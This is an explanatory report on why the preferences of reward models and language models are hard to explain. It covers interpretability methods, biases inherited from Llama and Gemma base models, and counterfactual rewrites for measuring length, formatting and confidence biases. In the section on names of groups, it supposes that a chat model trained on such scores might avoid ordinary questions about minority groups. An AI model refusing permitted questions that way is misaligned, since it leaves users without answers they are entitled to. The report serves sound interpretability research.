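# Why we cannot yet explain why a language model or reward model prefers one output to another

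## What a model's preference is and what would count as explaining it

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a numerical score. Developers use reward models to train the language models behind chat assistants. Given two responses to the same prompt, a language model assigns one a higher probability, and a reward model gives one a higher score. We call this measurable tendency a preference, without claiming that the network wants anything.

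Suppose a reward model is given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?" and scores "The capital of Australia is Canberra" at 3.1 and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" at 1.1. Anyone with the network's weights can reproduce both scores, repeat the comparison on a thousand other pairs, and print every intermediate number. But nobody can yet fully explain how a real model's internal computation produces such a gap. Two explanations fit this pair equally well. The network may retrieve the fact that Canberra is the capital, and a later step may give the first answer a higher score because it matches that fact. Or the network may not retrieve the fact, and may score the first answer higher because "Canberra" appears more often in the careful, encyclopedic prose that human judges tend to like.

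### Preference in a language model

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the preference for response A over response B, given prompt x, is

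$$\log P(A \mid x) - \log P(B \mid x) = \sum_t \log P(a_t \mid x, a_{<t}) - \sum_t \log P(b_t \mid x, b_{<t}).$$

The two Australian sentences share the words "The capital of Australia is", so the probabilities of those tokens cancel in the comparison, leaving only the city name and the full stop. Suppose each city name is one token, and a language model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and the full stop after it 0.8, but gives "Sydney" 0.3 and the full stop after it 0.9. The products are 0.40 and 0.27, and the log of their ratio is about 0.39, or odds of about 1.5 to 1 for Canberra. The city names alone would give a log ratio of 0.51. The full stop lowers it by 0.12 because the model is slightly less likely to end the sentence after "Canberra" than after "Sydney", a difference unrelated to which city is the capital.

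Longer responses make this contamination worse. Each extra token multiplies the response's probability by a number below one, so ten tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.11 and twenty give about 0.01. Summed log-probability therefore favours short responses. Dividing it by the number of tokens removes that bias, but the result is a different quantity and can reverse the ranking. Wording also affects the score. A model that gives nearly all its probability to the right answer still splits it among "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and every other phrasing, so a wrong answer in a common phrasing can score higher than a right one in a rare phrasing.

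Researchers can avoid both problems by listing the options in the prompt and having the model reply with a single letter. The preference is then the difference between the two letters' logits, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) used this set-up for choices between investment portfolios. The models ranked the portfolios consistently and turned down options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to another place in the menu could change its logit, and adding a plainly inferior third option could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The order of preference was therefore fairly stable, but its strength varied with the menu. A logit difference measures a model's preference under a particular prompt, which matters when researchers fit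 one number, a fitted utility, to each option across many prompts.

### Preference in a reward model

Developers usually start a reward model from an existing language model, remove the layer that produces logits and put in its place a layer with a single output. They then train it on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response a judge preferred. The Bradley-Terry formula links scores to comparisons:

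$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the score and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a score difference of 2, as between Canberra and Sydney, gives about 0.88.

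The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding ten to both would change nothing. It therefore makes little sense to ask why the Canberra sentence scores 3.1, but we can try to explain the gap of 2. The formula also doesn't take truth into account, since the 0.88 is a prediction about judges. The scale of the scores differs from model to model. In *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, Nadaf (2026) measured average gaps of 4.5 to 9.4 in one public reward model, Skywork, and of 0.02 to 0.10 in another, ArmoRM, which combines nineteen separate objectives. A gap of 2 would therefore be modest in Skywork but very large in ArmoRM.

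These gaps pass into language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable while penalising drift away from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the result that this procedure approximates:

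$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x, y)\big)$$

The starting model is π_base, the tuned model is π_r, β sets how strongly the reward affects the tuned model, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to one. For two responses to the same prompt, Z_x cancels, and the new log-odds equal the old log-odds plus β times the reward gap. With β at 1, the language model's log-odds in favour of Canberra would rise from 0.39 to 2.39, or about 11 to 1. Whatever produced the gap in the reward model, whether knowledge of capitals or a bias toward encyclopedic words, now affects what the language model writes.

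### Inside the network

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

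$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where h′ is the stream just after attention has added its part. In the two models that Nadaf studied there are 32 layers, and the stream at each position holds 4,096 numbers. A reward model of the Skywork type computes its score from the stream at the last token only, as w·h + b, where w is a fixed vector called the reward direction. Attention must therefore carry whatever matters about "capital", "Australia" and "Canberra" to that last position before the final layer. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can split the score into a direct contribution from each component (attribution), or swap one component's output for its value on another input and see what happens (activation patching).

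Much of this research relies on the observation that networks often encode a concept as a direction, a pattern across those thousands of numbers that can be present to varying degrees. Researchers use linear probes to find these directions. To build a probe for truth, a researcher would record the residual stream on many true and false statements about capitals and fit a weighted sum of its entries that tells them apart. High accuracy on new statements shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the network uses it. As Barez and colleagues point out, the stream can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads, and a probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the property, such as how common a word is. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and count only the accuracy above that baseline.

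Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the stream while the network runs. If adding the "true statement" direction raises the score of the Sydney sentence, the direction affects the score. Nadaf steered Skywork along a direction for agreement with the user, and the reward rose by about one unit for each unit added. Researchers can also delete a direction from the stream and watch for a change. If nothing changes, the direction may still matter, because a second copy of the information elsewhere may keep the behaviour going. Successful steering also does not show that a direction is the only one involved. Researchers have found a direction that pushes chat models towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues warn that other structures may carry refusal as well.

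### Four answers to one question

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question. But "Why does Canberra outscore Sydney?" can have at least four kinds of answer, and each needs its own evidence.

An answer may state a regularity in behaviour, such as that a reward model scores true capitals above false ones. Supporting it requires pairs that weren't used to form the rule and on which rival rules predict different preferences. If the model prefers Ankara to Istanbul and Ottawa to Toronto, it could be favouring either the true capital or the less famous city. Comparing Paris with Lyon distinguishes the two rules, because Paris is both the capital and the more famous city.

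An explanation may instead name an attribute of the text that changes the score. The evidence for this is an edit that alters only that attribute, which is hard to make. Replacing Canberra with Sydney changes whether the sentence is true, but it also replaces a rarer name with a more common one. A second pair helps separate the two effects. In "The largest city in Australia is Sydney", the more common name is the true one, so if the Canberra version still scored higher, truth could hardly be the reason.

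Another way to explain a preference is to trace it to its source, either the comparisons used in training or the language model on which the developers built the reward model. To show this, researchers have to retrain the reward model with only the suspected cause changed. Christian and colleagues trained reward models from two families of language model, Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. After about 77,000 comparisons, the Llama version still ranked words for achievement higher than the Gemma version did, and the Gemma version ranked words for relationships higher. This is good evidence about where a preference came from, but it doesn't show what happens inside either network when it scores a word. The researchers say that finding out how reward models inherit these preferences will take other tools.

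A mechanistic explanation describes which parts of the network compute what and how their outputs combine into the score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require one to concern the network itself rather than the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, give a step-by-step causal chain, and make predictions that could turn out false. The evidence for such an explanation comes from intervening on the parts it identifies.

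All four answers can be true of the same pair. Mistakes come from using evidence for one answer to support another, and the most common mistake is probably presenting an accurate probe as a mechanism.

### Testing a mechanistic explanation

Someone might propose that the invented model works as follows. Attention brings information about "Australia" and the city name together at the last position. An MLP in layer 18 then adds a direction that represents "this matches the stored capital", and this direction contributes to the reward because it overlaps with the reward direction. Three tests would help evaluate this claim.

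An explanation of a preference should predict new cases. If a network prefers the right answer to a question about a country's capital because it has stored that capital, it should also prefer Wellington to Auckland for New Zealand, and the gap should vanish for countries whose capitals it has not stored. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring an explanation's benefit by how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour with it than without it.

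An explanation should also predict the effects of interventions. If we replace the output of that MLP with its output on the Sydney sentence, the gap should shrink by the amount the explanation implies, while the gap between a polite and a rude reply should not change. Predicting new cases is not enough, because a lookup table of capitals would reproduce the rankings perfectly without describing anything in the network. Calculating each component's direct contribution to the score exactly is not enough either. When Nadaf ranked components by direct contribution and then by the effect of swapping them, the average rank correlation was −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM, where 1 would be full agreement. Those averages rest on three response pairs per model, but they are enough to show that the two rankings can fail to agree at all.

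Interventions also need controls, because a large enough push in almost any direction will change something. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) studied whether a language model's explanation of its own answer reuses the computation that produced the answer. It compared each positive result with a matched control that carried no information about the variable being studied. Three different kinds of estimate looked favourable at first, but none was sufficient evidence when compared with its control.

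Finally, the explanation should account for most of the score. If the proposed mechanism produces only 0.3 of the gap of 2, it may be real, but the preference is still mostly unexplained. Barez and colleagues report that circuits, meaning sets of components that together produce a behaviour, usually account for 60–80% of the variation in that behaviour. They concede that such cut-offs lack a firm theoretical basis. A circuit that accounts for 70% of the variation across many inputs can also still fail to explain the particular pair being studied.

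Even these tests may not single out one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that analysed the same small network on the same algebraic task and published contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. The paper recommends preferring explanations that are simple, hard to adjust after the fact and successful on data gathered later.

Simplicity also matters because, taken literally, the three tests could be passed perfectly by the complete list of weights and arithmetic steps. Running the network predicts every new case and every intervention, and accounts for all of the score. But we already have that list. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that researchers have every weight and operation of networks that play Go, and still cannot say how the network chooses one move over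 another. Someone with the list can learn that Wellington beats Auckland only by doing the whole calculation, which tells them nothing about the next pair. An explanation has to be short enough to use in place of the calculation. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) likewise requires, at minimum, a description more compressed than a list of all the weights and activity values.

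Full access does not by itself produce such a description. *Towards a Cognitive Computational Neuroscience of Auditory Phantom Perceptions* (2020) describes how Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience analyses to a simulated 1970s microprocessor, which engineers understand down to the individual transistor. The results resembled published findings about brains, but none revealed how the chip works.

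Researchers disagree about whether a short description always exists. Lillicrap and Kording doubt it. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, but no one has found a compact way to value a position in Go, and much of what a capable network knows consists of particular facts that no rule would generate. They would rather explain the training procedure, which fits in a few pages of code. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture instead that people can understand the algorithms that let networks generalise, a view they call the principle of explanatory optimism. The Canberra example suggests that both sides may be partly right, because the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia cannot be reduced to anything simpler, but the routine that looks up a capital and turns it into a score might be the same for every country.

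## What reward models favour and how much comes from pretraining

A reward model can score any text, so one way to learn what it favours is to score every response of a given length and rank them. This is practical if the responses are one token long. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, using the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Google's Gemma 2, and looked at the highest and lowest scorers. The vocabularies include word fragments, emoji and scraps of code. This method, called exhaustive token search, always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer, which sampling answers from a language model could easily miss.

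The ten reward models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Nine were in its top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with 2 billion parameters. The base model, the language model from which reward training starts, was a version of Llama 3 for six of them and Gemma 2 for the other four.

One developer trained two of the ten reward models on the same preference data, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" (4.56) and "felicity" (4.47) highest, followed closely by "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own). The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest (3.36) and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest scores differed even more, going mostly to slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model and mostly to fragments of programming code in the Llama-based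 one.

Capitalisation also affects the score. In the Llama-based model, "LOVE" scores 3.25, "Love" 2.67 and "love" 2.28. Changing "love" to "LOVE" therefore adds 0.97, while replacing "Love" with "Freedom" adds 0.59. These lists rank strings of characters, so treating them as a ranking of values is an interpretation.

In the same study, reward models that shared a base model ranked tokens more alike, and sharing a base model alone explained about 27% of the variance in similarity. But in a regression that included base model, developer, size and leaderboard position, leaderboard position was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.69 against 0.05 for base model. Ten models give only 45 pairs, and the pairs overlap. On this evidence, inheritance from the base model was only a reasonable guess.

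### Framing, frequency and the names of groups

The same study compared the scores with dictionaries that rate words for emotional tone. For "the greatest thing ever", positive words scored higher, and in eight of the ten models the scores distinguished degrees of positivity more sharply than degrees of negativity. For "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, and on average the scores distinguished degrees of negativity more sharply, although only five models showed this individually. Christian and colleagues worry about safety because developers usually ask raters which response is better, not which is worse, and this may leave reward models poor at telling bad responses apart.

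Many tokens also scored badly as answers to both a question and its opposite, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both. So the network does not just look up a fixed value for each word and flip its sign when the question is negative. A mechanistic explanation would have to describe how the network combines the word with the question.

More frequent English words tended to score higher. This held in all ten models for "the best thing ever", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". But positive words are more common in English, and when the researchers controlled for emotional tone, the counts became two, five and eight. The researchers suggest that the base model's statistics about common tokens carry over into the reward. The evidence for this is decent for the "worst" question, but emotional tone seems to explain much of the apparent effect for "best".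 In the Australian example, a bias towards common words would favour Sydney, the more common name, so whatever explains the preference for Canberra would have to outweigh that bias.

Names of minority groups appeared near the bottom of several lists. In the Llama-based model above, "homosexuals" came second from last, below almost all the fragments of code. The researchers compared the models' rankings with human rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. Among roughly 7,500 topics, "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the users and averaged 6,591st across the reward models. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th for the users and averaged 5,913th across the models. The users are not a representative sample and they saw pictures, but neither difference seems likely to explain a gap of about six thousand places.

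Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is the cause, since raters would often have rejected responses in which these names appeared. They did not test this, but one result is consistent with it. A search for low-scoring short answers in the small Gemma-based model found "Jews" both when the prompt asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst. The model therefore seems to penalise any mention of the group. A chat model trained on such scores might learn to avoid the subject, even when a user asks an ordinary question about it.

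Reward models can also favour the opinions of some groups over those of others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) used seven older reward models to score the multiple-choice answers to 493 survey questions, then compared the scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended mostly on the model. The ranking of groups by how closely they matched varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The closest matches were with people from the American South and people with less formal education. The seven models did not share a base model, so the common pattern may come from similarities in their training texts or preference data, but we cannot tell which from this comparison.

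### The difference between Llama and Gemma

In 2026, Christian and colleagues tested the guess about inheritance by giving the same ten reward models 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They analysed the lists using a dictionary that psychologists had built and validated, rather than relying on their own reading. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

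When the question was positive, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was negative, both differences reversed. A general bonus for agency words would not explain the reversal, because it would make Llama-based models rank those words higher as answers to "the worst thing" too. In a second dictionary, of words for five moral concerns, the difference for care words reversed in the same way. But Llama-based models ranked authority words higher under both kinds of question, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher under both. A general bonus for the vocabulary could explain those three differences.

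The effect sizes for agency and communion were between 0.40 and 0.43 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. If the rankings follow bell curves, a value of 0.4 means that a random ranking from the favoured side is higher than a random one from the other side about 61% of the time. The difference is clearer at the top of the list, which matters most for training a chat model. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models therefore favour agency only by comparison with Gemma-based ones, since their top ten also contains more communion words than agency words.

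### Turning two language models into a reward

If the difference comes from the base models, it should already be present in them. Christian and colleagues found the same pattern, including the reversal, in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the dictionary. It appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the versions that had only been through pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text.

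They then compared whole vocabularies by treating the difference between two language models as a reward. If we take logarithms in the previous section's formula for a model tuned on a reward and solve for r, we get

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z_x.$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare two responses, and β only sets the scale. This leaves the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, known as the implicit reward. For any two language models, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second, as long as the first gives some probability to everything the second might write. This is true even if the second model was not made by tuning the first, as with Llama and Gemma.

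The raw log-ratio is hard to use because nearly all of a vocabulary consists of tokens that neither model would ever produce as an answer. Suppose the first model gives "Freedom" a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.6. The log-ratio is 1.79. Now take a scrap of code to which they give one in a trillion and one in a billion. Its log-ratio is 6.91, so it ranks far above "Freedom" although no user would ever see it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

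$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where p and q are the first and second model's probabilities for the token. This mixture-weighted log-ratio is 0.63 for "Freedom" and about 0.0000000035 for the scrap of code. Swapping the models flips the sign of every score and leaves the sizes alone, so the list runs from what one model favours to what the other does. But the weighted score is no longer the reward that would turn one model into the other. It combines how much the models disagree about a token with how likely they are to produce it.

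The team tested the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words for authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and then trying to recover the words from the probabilities alone. With the prompt format used in training, the mixture-weighted score and three of the seven alternatives each ranked all ten words in the top ten. Without that format, the mixture-weighted score tied for best with a version weighted only by the tuned model's probabilities. The researchers chose the mixture because it is symmetrical.

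Between Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the token most in Llama's favour was "Freedom". The token most in Gemma's favour was the pair of asterisks that marks bold text, followed by "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size, so the result is not a quirk of one small model. However, the pairings compare only two words on one question, and the models within each of the two families share much of their training, so this is weaker evidence than 21 independent replications would be.

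Any reward made from a log-ratio also calls for caution. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained ordinary reward models and log-ratio ones from the same six language models on the same data. The log-ratio models ranked paraphrased or translated responses less accurately than the ordinary ones did, because they depend more on the exact tokens. Raising the reward of one response could leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or even lower it. The high score for "Freedom" therefore does not guarantee a high score for "liberty" or for a paragraph praising self-government.

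### Training from different starting points

The stronger evidence comes from training reward models under controlled conditions. As the previous section described, a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model still differed after identical training on about 77,000 comparisons. Christian and colleagues saved each network every 1,000 steps, so they could see how the difference changed. It was widest at the start, narrowed over the first 4,000 steps and then stayed steady for more than half of the training. Training moved the two models towards each other by raising the Gemma-based model's scores for words like "choice" and the Llama-based model's for words like "families".

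They then repeated the training on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but it took around 100,000 comparisons to bring the Llama-based and Gemma-based models close together. A reward model built on a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data. Two public reward models, one Llama-based and one Gemma-based, also differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their developer had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. That method could preserve the base model's biases too, so we can't infer from these two models what 630,000 comparisons would do in ordinary training.

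The choice of base model also has a lasting effect on language models tuned on human feedback. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, tested how models balance honesty against kindness, for example when a friend asks about a bad cake. They tuned one Qwen and one Llama model with every combination of two feedback datasets and two training algorithms. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training. The datasets moved the models in the expected directions, and models tuned on the one that emphasises truthfulness gave more weight to information, but the Qwen and Llama profiles mostly remained different. The two did converge on one measure under one of the algorithms, so some effects of the base model last longer than others.

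These results are good evidence that part of what a reward model favours was present before it was trained on any comparisons. It is less clear where that part came from. The controlled runs started from instruction-tuned models, so the case for pretraining itself depends on the probabilities in the purely pretrained versions. Llama and Gemma also differ in size, vocabulary and architecture, not only in the text they were trained on. Attributing these preferences to the text would require pretraining two otherwise identical models on different text and building a reward model on each.

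The result also doesn't explain how the model computes the reward. If the developer of our invented model rebuilt it on another base, using the same comparisons, and the reward gap between Canberra and Sydney fell from 2 to 0.5, we would know that the first base was responsible for 1.5 of the gap, but not how the base produced that difference.

There is at least a plausible route by which a base model could shape the scores. Razin and colleagues show that what an ordinary reward model learns from one response carries over to others mainly through their hidden representations, which here means the final residual stream. The simplest case is a training step that changes only the reward direction w. If h⁺ and h⁻ are the final streams for the chosen and rejected responses, the step changes the score of any other response, with stream h, by

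$$\Delta r = \eta\,\sigma(-g)\; h \cdot (h^+ - h^-),$$

where g is the current reward gap between the two responses and η is the step size. A comparison therefore raises the score of every response whose stream points from the rejected one towards the chosen one. Which responses those are depends on how the base model arranges text in its stream. If praise for a helpful answer lies near "love" in Gemma's arrangement and near "freedom" in Llama's, identical comparisons would push the two reward models towards different words. Nobody has shown that this is what happens. Real training also changes the earlier layers.

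### From one word to a full response

Developers train chat models to give full responses, which have properties that a single word lacks. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied what reward models learn from preference data when the base model stays the same. They trained 25 reward models from one small Llama model, each on a different random subset of the data, and compared how well the models predicted people's choices on pairs they had trained on and pairs they had not. In the dataset whose responses came from 21 different language models, the best predictor of success was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models had learned the styles of popular chat models, and on new pairs they did badly when a person preferred a response from an unpopular one. They also relied too heavily on length and on whether a response complied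 with the request. Much of what they memorised came from pairs where people's preference was already strong, which helped them least with difficult cases.

These results are consistent with the finding about base models, because the design held the base model constant. They mean that preference data also introduce strong biases, and that exhaustive token search cannot detect a length bias. The studies do not give a single percentage for pretraining's share, which depends on the amount of data, the training method and the kind of response.

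Searches for longer answers give the best evidence that the one-word results extend further. Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from a string of tokens and repeatedly swaps one for another that raises the score. In the small Gemma-based model, it again found that strings about life and love score high and code scores low. It also found that "LOVE" between two bold markers scores 9.05, almost double the 4.56 of the bare word. The highest-scoring word and the twentieth differ by only about 0.7, so in this case formatting mattered much more than the choice of word. Many of the longer strings were barely grammatical, and a language model would almost never write them. Training on a reward multiplies a response's existing probability, so a high score has little effect on a response that is extremely rare to begin with.

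The choice of question probably matters too. "What is the greatest thing ever?" has no correct answer, so little in the prompt or the preference data can override the base model's influence. That influence might be weaker for a question about the capital of Australia. A more direct test would use pairs of full answers to an ordinary question, such as whether to take a job in another city. One answer would stress independence and the other family ties, with the same length, format and quality of advice. If Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models with identical training still preferred different answers, the one-word results would reflect a difference that affects what chat models tell people.

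## Finding the cause of a reward by rewriting the response

Comparing two responses that differ in only one attribute would directly show how that attribute affects the reward. Such pairs rarely occur naturally, so researchers create them by asking a language model to add or remove the attribute and leave the rest of the response unchanged. They then score both versions and treat the difference in score as the attribute's effect. The altered version is called a counterfactual rewrite.

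Suppose the attribute is confidence, and our invented reward model gives 2.4 to "Canberra is probably the capital of Australia". The rewriter returns "Canberra is the capital of Australia, and there is no doubt at all about that", which scores 3.3. Confidence appears to add 0.9, but the rewrite also increases the length from 7 words to 15. Suppose that changing "probably" to "definitely", which keeps the length at 7 words, raises the score only to 2.7. Confidence now seems to add 0.3, and the other 0.6 may come from the eight extra words or from the longer version's stronger emphasis. An attribute such as helpfulness can't be changed by swapping one word, so the rewriter will almost always change something else as well.

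Attributes tend to occur together, so comparing the average scores of existing confident and hesitant responses makes the problem worse, although it is simpler than rewriting them. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search for surface features that separate preferred from rejected responses in RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences. Among the safety questions, the odds ratio for apologetic refusals reached 161. Even in a subset designed to be neutral, length had an odds ratio of 2. The search did not use a reward model, so these ratios describe the benchmark. If a reward model responded only to safety, comparing its average scores on this data would still make it appear to reward apologies.

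### Contrastive explanations and double rewriting

In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) used a fixed list of fifteen attributes, including correctness, harmlessness, assertiveness and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o identified the relevant words in a pair of responses and used them to write a worse version of the winning response or a better version of the losing one. They call a rewrite that reversed the reward model's preference a counterfactual, and one that did not a semifactual. The method found reversals both by worsening the winner and by improving the loser for 69% of pairs in a harmlessness dataset, 80% in a helpfulness dataset and 33% in a dataset of much longer responses. Two other ways of generating rewrites achieved this for at most 26% of pairs.

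The method can show that two reward models agree for different reasons. Jiang and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture but different training data. Both preferred a reply that avoided giving out private information about a phone number. The first model reversed its preference when the reply became less appropriate, less relevant or less assertive. The second model kept its preference after those edits, but reversed it when the reply became less sensitive to privacy. Unlike the first model, it had trained on harmlessness data.

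Whether a preference reverses also depends on how far apart the two original scores were. The same 0.9 change in reward would reverse a gap of 0.5 but not a gap of 2. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the average change in reward. They also tried to remove the rewriter's side effects, having noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction. If the original contains typos and the rewrite does not, the difference in score includes the effect of correcting them. So they rewrote the rewrite to restore the original attribute, and compared the two rewritten versions.

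For a response y to prompt x, let y′ be the first rewrite, which switches the attribute, and y″ the second, which switches it back. For each response the estimator computes

$$\delta = \begin{cases} r(x, y') - r(x, y'') & \text{if } y \text{ lacks the attribute} \\ r(x, y'') - r(x, y') & \text{if } y \text{ has it} \end{cases}$$

and the estimated effect is the average of δ over all responses. The score of the original response never enters the calculation.

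To test this, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they knew. They took film reviews that began with a vowel, added typos to them, and estimated how much starting with a vowel affects the score from FsfairX, a public reward model built on Llama 3. The effect should be close to zero. One review, beginning "It wsa great to see smoe of", scored −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", had no typos and scored −5.6. Comparing it with the original would give the wrong estimate that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite began "It was great", also had no typos and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near it.

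The proof that this works rests on two assumptions. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The second is that they contribute to the reward separately from the attribute, so that the reward is a sum f(attribute) + g(side effects), leaving aside features that the rewriter never touches. The difference between the two rewrites is then

$$f(1) - f(0) + g(s_1) - g(s_2),$$

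where s₁ and s₂ are the side effects present in each version. If both come from the same distribution, the last two terms cancel on average.

The Canberra example violates the first assumption. Rewriting towards confidence adds words, and rewriting back towards hesitancy would probably remove them, so the two versions would still differ by about eight words and the estimate would stay near 0.9. Double rewriting cancels changes the rewriter makes in both directions, such as fixing typos, but not changes it makes in only one. The second assumption would fail if, say, a typo lowered the reward more in a confident answer than in a hesitant one. A good rewrite also has no independent standard, and Reber and colleagues concede that someone has to read the rewrites and judge them.

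### Length and formatting

Length is the best-known bias in reward models, and estimates of its size depend on how it is measured. Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to several leading reward models of 2024 and found much smaller effects of length than a comparison of averages gave. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. The developers of one of these models had set out to correct FsfairX's biases, including length, but double rewriting showed that the model had improved less than it seemed to.

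That conclusion does not hold for every reward model. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on grade-school maths problems, where a correct answer can grow longer without becoming wrong. Each problem had an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct one (171 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer over the incorrect one when their lengths were similar, but usually chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the models penalised length enough to prefer some short wrong answers to long right ones. Each correct answer was rewritten only once, so the differences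 may partly reflect other changes that came with the padding.

Fein and colleagues also measured the effect of confidence by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers. All five of their reward models preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong answers. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. A length penalty could explain part of this result in the newer models, but probably only a little, since the hedge adds just seven words, compared with the three hundred or so in the maths test.

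The effect of formatting on reward depends on the question, so an average over varied prompts can hide it. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had three language models add and remove formatting in responses, then scored the responses with a version of Skywork that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. Over 512 varied prompts, bold text raised the reward by 0.39 and emoji lowered it by 2.20. Lists made almost no difference (0.02) over those prompts, but raised the reward by 2.30 when users asked for a how-to guide.

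### Training a model to propose causes

A fixed list of attributes can't reveal one that nobody thought to include. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose causes in its own words, such as "Directly answers the question before providing additional context". The paper calls these proposals mechanisms, but this report calls them candidate explanations because each one describes the text.

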